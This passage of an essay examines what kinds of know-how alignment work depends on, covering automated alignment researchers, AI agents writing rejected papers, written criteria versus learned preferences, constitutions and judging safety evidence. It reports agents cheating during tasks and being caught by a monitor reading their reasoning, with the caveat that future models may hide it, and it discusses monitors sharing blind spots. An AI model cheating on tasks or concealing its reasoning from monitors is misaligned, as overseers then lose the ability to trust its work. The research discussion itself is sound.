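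The evidence about reading transcripts is less direct. In the cheating study, a monitoring model scanned the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 then read each suspicious case in full. The 39 cases are the ones these models caught, so the count doesn't measure how many more an experienced person would have found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor found most cheating attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal them in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not do so.

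A classifier could also do well on familiar faults but miss new ones that an expert might immediately find odd. To check this, researchers could, for instance, train it on resubmissions and imitated formats, then test it on disguised plans. Failure alone would not show that the expert's skill is collective, because the classifier might only need more varied examples. If it succeeded, it would help a newcomer by flagging the fault, but she would be no better at seeing it herself.

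### Automated researchers

Whole sequences of alignment work can now be mechanized, at least when someone has supplied a score. Chen and colleagues' agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten kinds of failure, one at a time.

| Failure | What the tests penalize |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
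| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing |
| Power seeking | Acting covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage the model does not need |
| Deception | Saying something under pressure that the model knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source does not support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what the model writes |
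| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing |

Four agents first surveyed the published research on the failure. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, and posted its score where the others could see it. The researchers tried the best methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and with Petri, a tool in which one model invents awkward situations for another and judges how it behaves. The methods reduced all ten failures on the hidden benchmark and nearly all under Petri.

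For comparison, 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten and could spend up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

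The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues say, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. Anthropic's most striking figures make the agents' advantage look larger than it was. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while six researchers' proposals closed 20 per cent on average. But the first figure is for the best methods found in a long search, and the second is an average of first attempts. The agents' method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal for deception.

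The study is still good evidence about the kind of know-how involved. These agents had never worked beside an alignment researcher, so they should have done badly if repairing a known failure depended on something people learn only from each other. They relied heavily on published research instead. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on published work. Without the survey of published research, the share of the gap they closed on sycophancy fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, although this was a single run. The agents could apparently discover through trial and error whatever the papers left out. The skill of proposing, testing and adjusting a repair is therefore explicit by mechanization when there is a score to raise. Two other projects support this conclusion. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes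 an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with very little human help, and Anthropic reports that its agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it.

People did the rest of the work before the agents started. They decided that these ten failures mattered, chose the benchmarks, and read roughly 25 examples and 25 responses from each benchmark to check that the model was misbehaving rather than misunderstanding the question. These choices affected the results, since agents that worked on a single benchmark did not find a method that held up elsewhere. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version of the study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a repair works. The paper refers more carefully to "pre-specified"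 benchmarks. Fallible people specified them, and some contain a community's judgement. One of the sycophancy benchmarks draws on a Reddit forum where users vote on who was in the wrong in a quarrel, and the privacy benchmarks depend on social and legal norms about the proper use of information. An agent can raise its score on such a benchmark without assessing whether the verdicts are still right.

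People also decided what harm to look for. Anthropic's summary says the repairs did not degrade the models' capabilities, but according to the paper's appendix, instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods passed because the tests were too small to distinguish such drops from chance. Chen and colleagues accept that their check rules out a collapse in capabilities but not smaller losses.

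The experiment with Claude Sonnet 5 has a similar limit. After about 60 hours, its data had closed 65 per cent of the stronger model's gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. But it had spent those hours raising its score on Petri, and the final figures also came from Petri. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that none of this helps with a failure that nobody has noticed or measured. Choosing what to measure next depends partly on research taste.

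### Drawing out what experts leave unsaid

Language models may also help people put their know-how into words. Cho and colleagues started with 700 exchanges in which a novice and an expert tutor had each replied to a child's mistake in mathematics. In earlier research, interviewers had questioned four expert tutors and described their thinking as three steps. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the exchanges and asked it to infer the experts' thinking from their replies, and it produced eight steps.

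About 90 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics then read the experts' steps, and a similar number read the steps GPT-4o had drawn from the experts' behaviour. Other groups read different guidance or none. All the groups replied to new mistakes, and GPT-4o rated the replies out of ten. Novices without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts. The gap was 0.43 points for those who read the experts' steps, and it disappeared for those who read GPT-4o's.

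Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell, but the knowledge that made the difference seems to have been tellable, and either left untold or told badly. The novices became more caring than those who had the experts' steps, but not significantly more useful. The most likely reason is an instruction to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, which any of the four tutors could have given. Their own steps did include encouraging the student, but as one of about ten options under a heading on strategy. Like the remark about pork fat, it was written down with no sign of how much it mattered. In Collins's terms, the model had corrected a mismatched salience.

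The advantage may also be smaller than it looks. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, general tips from a college's tutoring website worked about as well overall as the eight steps, though the eight steps produced more useful replies. With the eight steps, GPT-4o's replies also scored higher than those of the experts whose knowledge it was supposed to have extracted. Perhaps it had improved on the experts, or perhaps the rating gives more weight to praise than experts think it should.

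A different approach is to have a model ask the questions. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that questions employees one by one about an undocumented table of data and follows up on whatever is still missing. It recovered everything in 94.9 per cent of 864 trials, sometimes without reaching the one specialist who knew it all. However, the employees were also language models, and the researchers had given them facts they could state when asked. The trials therefore tested whether an agent can find scattered relational knowledge, a real problem in large companies, but not whether it can get a person to mention something she has forgotten is unusual or has a reason to hide.

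Both methods would be easy to try on alignment know-how. A laboratory could give a model several hundred transcripts that experienced researchers had marked as suspicious or harmless, and ask it to write a guide to how the researchers decide. It could then give one group of newcomers this guide, another a guide written by the researchers, and a third general advice about reading carefully, and compare how many faults each group found in new transcripts. The faults should be ones the laboratory had planted or confirmed from logs, so that no group could score well merely by sounding like an expert. If the model's guide brought newcomers up to the researchers' level, most of what the researchers had been unable to explain would be relational. If a classifier trained on the same transcripts matched the researchers but no guide helped the newcomers, the skill would be somatic.

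## Sorting alignment know-how: judgement of research and of behaviour

A laboratory that plants faults in transcripts can check which newcomers have found them. No such check exists for judgements about whether a research question is worth two years' work, whether a model's reply to an awkward request was acceptable, or whether the evidence that a system is safe is good enough. Experienced people make these judgements all the time and often cannot fully explain them. Without a way to check the judgements, it is harder to tell whether a mentor has a skill she can't describe, an opinion her colleagues happen to share, or good reasons that nobody has asked her for.

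### Research taste

"Research taste" is researchers' term for the ability to choose well when no method dictates the choice. Neel Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers and runs the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, uses it to cover choosing a problem and deciding which odd results to chase, which experiment will give a clear answer, and when to give up. He doesn't think taste is mystical or innate, and compares acquiring it to training a neural network on examples that arrive slowly. A researcher may know within hours whether an experiment was well designed, but may wait months to learn whether the project was a good idea.

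Nanda's advice to newcomers is a good reason to call taste relational. Newcomers should guess a mentor's answer and her reasons before asking her which of two experiments to run. If they guess wrong, they should find out what she knew that they didn't, and repeat her argument back until she agrees they have understood it. This works only if mentors can state their reasons, and often they can. "You'll be able to explain away the result whichever way it comes out" is a complete and useful objection, but a mentor may not have said it because she thought it obvious. Nanda also counts a good deal of ordinary knowledge as part of taste, such as which techniques exist and what each can show.

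But he also describes feelings that come before any reasons, such as excitement, boredom, or an uneasy sense that a result he likes has some other explanation. These feelings come from one person's long experience, as a chess grandmaster's do. Colleagues' opinions also have no bearing on some questions, such as whether an experiment can distinguish two hypotheses. If a program trained on the records of a thousand projects could predict which experiments would be inconclusive, this part of taste would pass the test for somatic knowledge.

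The best evidence that taste is collective is Nanda's observation that it often transfers poorly from other fields. A physicist who moves into alignment brings the same brain and habits of careful design, yet she may pick problems that her new colleagues find pointless. What they count as a contribution depends on what they already believe, are tired of and hope to do next. It is much harder for her to look up whether anyone would care about a new result than whether a result has already been published.

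The answer therefore depends on the decision. Designing an experiment that will give a clear answer is mostly relational and somatic, while choosing a question that will interest colleagues is mostly collective. But most people in alignment also want their research to make AI systems safer, and agreeing that it does so won't make it true. The evidence may take many years to arrive. Meanwhile, researchers train their intuitions on quicker signals, such as a mentor's approval, acceptances and citations. A researcher may learn to recognise what other researchers praise and mistake this for a feel for what will reduce danger.

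### Two rejected papers

Testing AI agents is a rough way to see how far someone can get in research from published work alone. The agents in the automated-researchers study did well when people gave them a score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such a score. They asked an agent to answer the central question of a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. The original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as they would any other submission.

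They did this for two papers, using Claude Opus 4.8. One was about whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits, then measure and adjust each one by changing the model's weights. The other was about an alarm for when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because the data has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, rented processors for experiments, and web access.

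The agents did almost all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the results. People had to fix one software fault, and they also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Eleven collaborators had predicted whether an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors. Nine expected it to happen, but it did not. The authors still rejected both papers, giving the personality paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

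The table sorts the main complaints and failures by kind, which Kirgis and colleagues did not do.

| What went wrong | What the agent lacked | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Both papers exceeded the page limit | Nothing, since it had the rule and broke it | Explicit |
| Personality: the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured success by counting words typical of that trait | A warning that this may be circular | Relational |
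| Alarm: the agent tried a few internal signals and concluded that none could work | A point of logic that anyone can state | Relational at most |
| Alarm: the method it recommended was already in print | Recognition that two methods with different descriptions were the same | Relational, perhaps partly somatic |
| Personality: the agent picked its five traits by hand | A sense of which choices the field accepts as principled | Partly collective |
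| Personality: readers could not see what the method was for | A sense of what colleagues want to be able to do | Collective |
| Both: the agent dropped its ambitious ideas after small, weak tests | A feel for when the test is at fault and not the idea | Unsorted, perhaps somatic |

The five traits were formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the personality paper, would have preferred a list with some justification, such as the five dimensions psychologists use to describe personality. Psychologists have evidence for those dimensions in people, but a language model need not vary in the same ways. Part of the appeal of the five dimensions is that other researchers already accept them.

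The agents also gave up early. The one working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left, and then argued that the kind of alarm requested was impossible. Neither agent had the patience that Checkhov taught the Glasgow physicists.

Most of the complaints fit into a sentence, but telling the agents was not enough. Each agent could send drafts to a second model acting as a referee and to outside reviewing tools, and the feedback covered many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, including the hand-picked traits. Both agents added caveats and reduced their claims rather than starting again, and Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting". The serious objections appeared alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave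 them all similar weight. A mentor can say which objection is fatal to a particular paper, but that won't teach a newcomer how to weigh the objections to the next one.

The model acting as referee may not have known how to weigh them either. It never recommended acceptance, but both papers were poor, so this doesn't show whether it recognized bad research or would have rejected any paper.

Two cases prove little. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. Africa remarked that the agent had missed the point of his team's paper, but that is a fair complaint only if his team's approach to the question was the best one. Nobody gave a capable human outsider the same six days. The coauthors also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, showed poor judgement or stuck too closely to an early idea, and some of the core team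 were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. When GPT-5.6 Sol tried the alarm question, it failed in similar ways, although it found a real dataset to test on. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, whereas the Claude agents left more than half of theirs unspent. Agents that manage money this badly and overlook a page limit may have failed for reasons unrelated to a community's standards.

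### Written criteria against examples

There is far more evidence on the narrower question of how accurately written criteria predict a community's choices. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements of them. From these they built 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: mathematics, programming, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements were decisions people had already made, such as an editor putting a story on a home page, a conference accepting a paper, or readers voting for a joke.

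For each task they compared three ways of predicting the decision. The first used only checks a program can run, such as whether code passes its tests. The second added criteria stated in words, such as whether every inference in a proof is justified, and a language model scored each text on them. The third, which they call the full model, received these scores and the text itself. All three learned from past decisions, but the first two could learn only how much weight to give each criterion, while the full model could pick up anything in the text that distinguished the winners.

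They scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser. Guessing would score 0.5, so they counted only what a method achieved above that:

share captured by criteria = (criteria score − 0.5) / (full model's score − 0.5)

The criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792 on votes for stories in a Reddit writing forum. The share is therefore 0.165/0.292, or about 57 per cent. The other 43 per cent is the articulability gap, the part of a shared judgement that a model trained on examples predicts but a model given written criteria does not.

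The next table gives the average share for each field, over the 19 tasks that they examined most closely for causes of the gap.

| Field | Share captured by written criteria |
|---|---|
| Peer review | 61% |
| Fiction | 61% |
| Humour | 85% |
| Programming | 86% |
| Public comments on proposed regulations | 87% |
| Mathematics | 88% |
| Press releases | 89% |

Criteria such as "misdirection" worked well for humour, which Spangher and colleagues had expected to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. This is probably because the language model applying the criteria had been trained on a great many jokes. A reader who knew less would learn much less from the same few words, as with the beer mat about holograms. In mathematics, by contrast, checks of correctness barely predicted which answer the person asking a question would accept.

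In peer review, written criteria captured 64 per cent of what the full model could predict about prizes, 61 per cent for acceptance and 58 per cent for citations. These are not shares of the whole judgement, because the full model also misses much of what decides whether a paper is accepted. At one conference, the average recommendation of half a paper's reviewers predicted the final decision with a score of 0.881, partly because the decision takes those recommendations into account. Models given only the text scored below 0.78.

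The gap might simply mean that they had missed some good criteria. They used four automatic methods to search for criteria, and also drew on a collection of 53,413 that people had written. To estimate the value of those still missing, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen:

value still to find ≤ *G* × *μ* / (1 − *μ*)

Here *G* is the improvement from the latest round of searching and *μ* is the fraction of that round's proposals that were new. If the latest round raised the score by 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals were new, all the undiscovered criteria together should add no more than 0.004 × 0.2/0.8, or 0.001. The limit assumes that searches tend to find the most valuable criteria first, so one odd but powerful criterion could exceed it. Better prompts for the language model that applied the criteria added at most 0.05. The researchers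 also adjusted for clues unrelated to quality, such as the time of day when somebody posted a story.

### What the gap might be

Across 28 tasks, the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (correlation 0.46). It was usually smallest when experts picked a few winners and largest when a crowd voted. For fiction, written criteria predicted experts' best-of lists as well as the full model did. Spangher and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with collective tacit knowledge, but say they have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge. They have ruled out several other explanations but have not separated somatic from collective knowledge.

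Their caution is justified. A correlation of 0.46 is moderate, and the tasks are not independent, since several share texts or judges. In a related search, they tried about forty explanations for the differences between fields, including the number of judges, and they warn that none of the results would remain significant after correcting for the number tried. Turner could also accept the result, since a model can predict the total of a thousand votes even if each voter has a different reason.

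Part of the gap may also be relational. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and an experienced editor might quickly state one that the search never proposed. Two people examined texts that the full model rated highly but the criteria did not, and most often noticed clear writing, a twist or novelty. These qualities are easy to name but harder to recognize, and knowing their names helps little. Novelty also depends on what others have written. The full model had trained on thousands of texts from the same field, so it may have had some idea of what was new. Spangher and colleagues count this as part of what people learn by joining a culture, but a newcomer could get at least some of it by reading.

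### Prediction without reasons

Suppose a conference trained such a model on its past decisions, and the model agreed with the committee as often as two committees agree with each other. The committee's judgement would then be explicit by mechanization, because a machine could make it, but not by elaboration, because the model would give rejected authors a number without reasons. New reviewers could not learn the judgement by inspecting the model's weights, but they could practise on old papers and compare their answers with the model's, much as Nanda advises newcomers to predict what their mentors will say.

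Like the program trained on haircuts, the model would have learned the taste of particular years, and would need retraining on newer decisions once that taste changed. Written criteria go out of date too, but a reader can find the outdated lines and cross them out. To find out whether the model is outdated, the conference would have to keep making some decisions without it and compare them with the model's recommendations. If organizers accepted every recommendation, their newest examples would repeat the old taste.

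Even an honest comparison would need many papers. Kirgis and colleagues recount that NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same submissions, and that the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions. With 100 papers, chance alone would typically move that figure by about four percentage points, so a small decline in the model's agreement with the committee could easily go unnoticed.

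### Applying a constitution

None of the 42 tasks concerned a language model's behaviour, so nobody yet knows how large the gap is for judgements under a constitution. The closest tasks asked which posts Reddit's moderators would remove. Written criteria carried between 0.13 and 0.28 bits of information about each decision when Spangher and colleagues analysed one forum at a time, but only 0.07 to 0.12 when they pooled several forums. One bit would settle a yes-or-no question with even odds. How informative a criterion is therefore seems to vary between communities. Part of the reason may be relational, because each forum publishes its own rules and a newcomer can read them.

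Suppose a model's constitution includes the principle "be frank without being needlessly unkind". A man shows the model the eulogy he will read in an hour and asks whether it is any good. The model replies that the second half repeats the first. Some graders find this reply helpful and others find it cruel, though all have read the same principle.

The person who wrote the principle may be able to settle the matter. She might say that when it is too late for a rewrite, the model should mention only mistakes that would embarrass the speaker. Unlike a language, a constitution has authors who can decide some points, as the Swedish government decided which side of the road people should drive on. Their intentions are relational knowledge, and a book of decided cases would record many of them.

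A grader who has read ten thousand replies may also sense that one is condescending before she can find the phrase that makes it so. Her speed probably comes from somatic knowledge, and a classifier might match it. But whether a remark is condescending depends on how people take it, so her somatic knowledge explains how quickly she notices the fault, but not why it counts as a fault.

Countries and generations differ on which remarks are needlessly unkind just before a funeral, and this is the main reason to call the judgement collective. Research on food inspectors, cited by Spangher and colleagues, provides some evidence for this. Inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time, and reviewing one another's work, rather than adding rules, reduced the disagreement. Their knowledge could still be relational if they were telling each other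 things that nobody had thought to write down. One could check by giving notes of their discussions to inspectors who had not taken part. If the notes reduced disagreement as much as the discussions did, the knowledge was relational, but if the inspectors had to keep meeting to keep agreeing, it was probably collective.

Grading against a constitution thus depends on the ordinary meaning of words such as "unkind", which its writers do not control, as well as on the intentions they can write down. A language model has already learned much about how people use such words, which is probably why a fairly short document can guide it at all. Good behaviour does not show that the document was complete, because the model supplied much of what was missing.

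Training a model on a constitution or rubric alone is therefore risky, because the model is rewarded only for meeting the written criteria. Spangher and colleagues had language models write several responses to each of many prompts, then ranked the responses by the criteria and by the full model. The full model's top response averaged about the 70th percentile in the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top response averaged only about the 60th percentile in the full model's. Choosing by the criteria thus seems to lose more of the unstated preference than choosing by the full model loses of the stated one. This is only suggestive, since no people judged these responses or trained a model on either ranking. For papers written by people, however, citations showed which ones other researchers had used more. When the two methods ranked different papers higher, the more cited paper was the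 full model's choice 4.4 times as often as the criteria's.

It would still be safer for developers to keep constitutions and use them alongside models of what people like. People often reward flattery, and one purpose of a constitution is to forbid some things that users would enjoy. It would also be safer to look for cases where fresh human judgements repeatedly differ from grades based on the constitution. Sometimes people will be able to explain the difference, and developers can add a line to the constitution. If the same sort of disagreement continues however many lines they add, people should go on judging those cases themselves.

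### Whether the evidence is good enough

Someone also has to judge whether a system will keep behaving well after its release. Nanda told the career advice organization 80,000 Hours that confidence in safety requires a portfolio of methods. He has come to favour probes, among others, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. He suggested that checking one generation of systems well might make people more confident about the next, then added, "Or maybe not. I don't know, it's really complicated."

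Much of a good assessor's knowledge of what to ask is relational, because it could be written down as a list. She asks whether the tests resembled real use, whether the model could detect that it was being tested, and how many versions of a test the developers tried before reporting one. Some of her knowledge is ordinary statistics. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, she can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 perfect trials, the rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, which would mean 10,000 failures a day for a system that handles a million requests a day.

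A portfolio of methods is harder to assess. Suppose each of three methods would miss a dangerous system one time in five. If they fail independently, all three will miss it less than one time in a hundred (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008), but if they share a blind spot, all three could miss it one time in five. The results may look the same either way, so the assessor has to think of what could make all the methods fail at once. One example might be that they all depend on the model's written reasoning being honest. This knowledge is also relational, but it is logistically demanding.

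An experienced assessor may also feel uneasy about evidence that looks sound. That feeling deserves some trust if she has often found out whether her earlier judgements were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and someone who judges whether a chatbot will give bad refunds may hear within a week. But someone who judges whether a system could cause a catastrophe gets almost no such feedback. Her unease is still worth investigating, though nobody can yet say whether it reflects skill.

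How much evidence is enough is partly a collective question. People accept risks on the road that they would not accept from an airline, and no measurement of an AI system can determine how small its risk should be or who should prove it. A regulator can write down a limit, but assessors still have to decide whether a doubtful test counts towards it, and they will probably become stricter after an accident. Whether the system is dangerous does not depend on their decision. Newcomers can learn what assessors accept by working with them, but somebody has to look for failures in the systems that passed to find out whether that standard is high enough.
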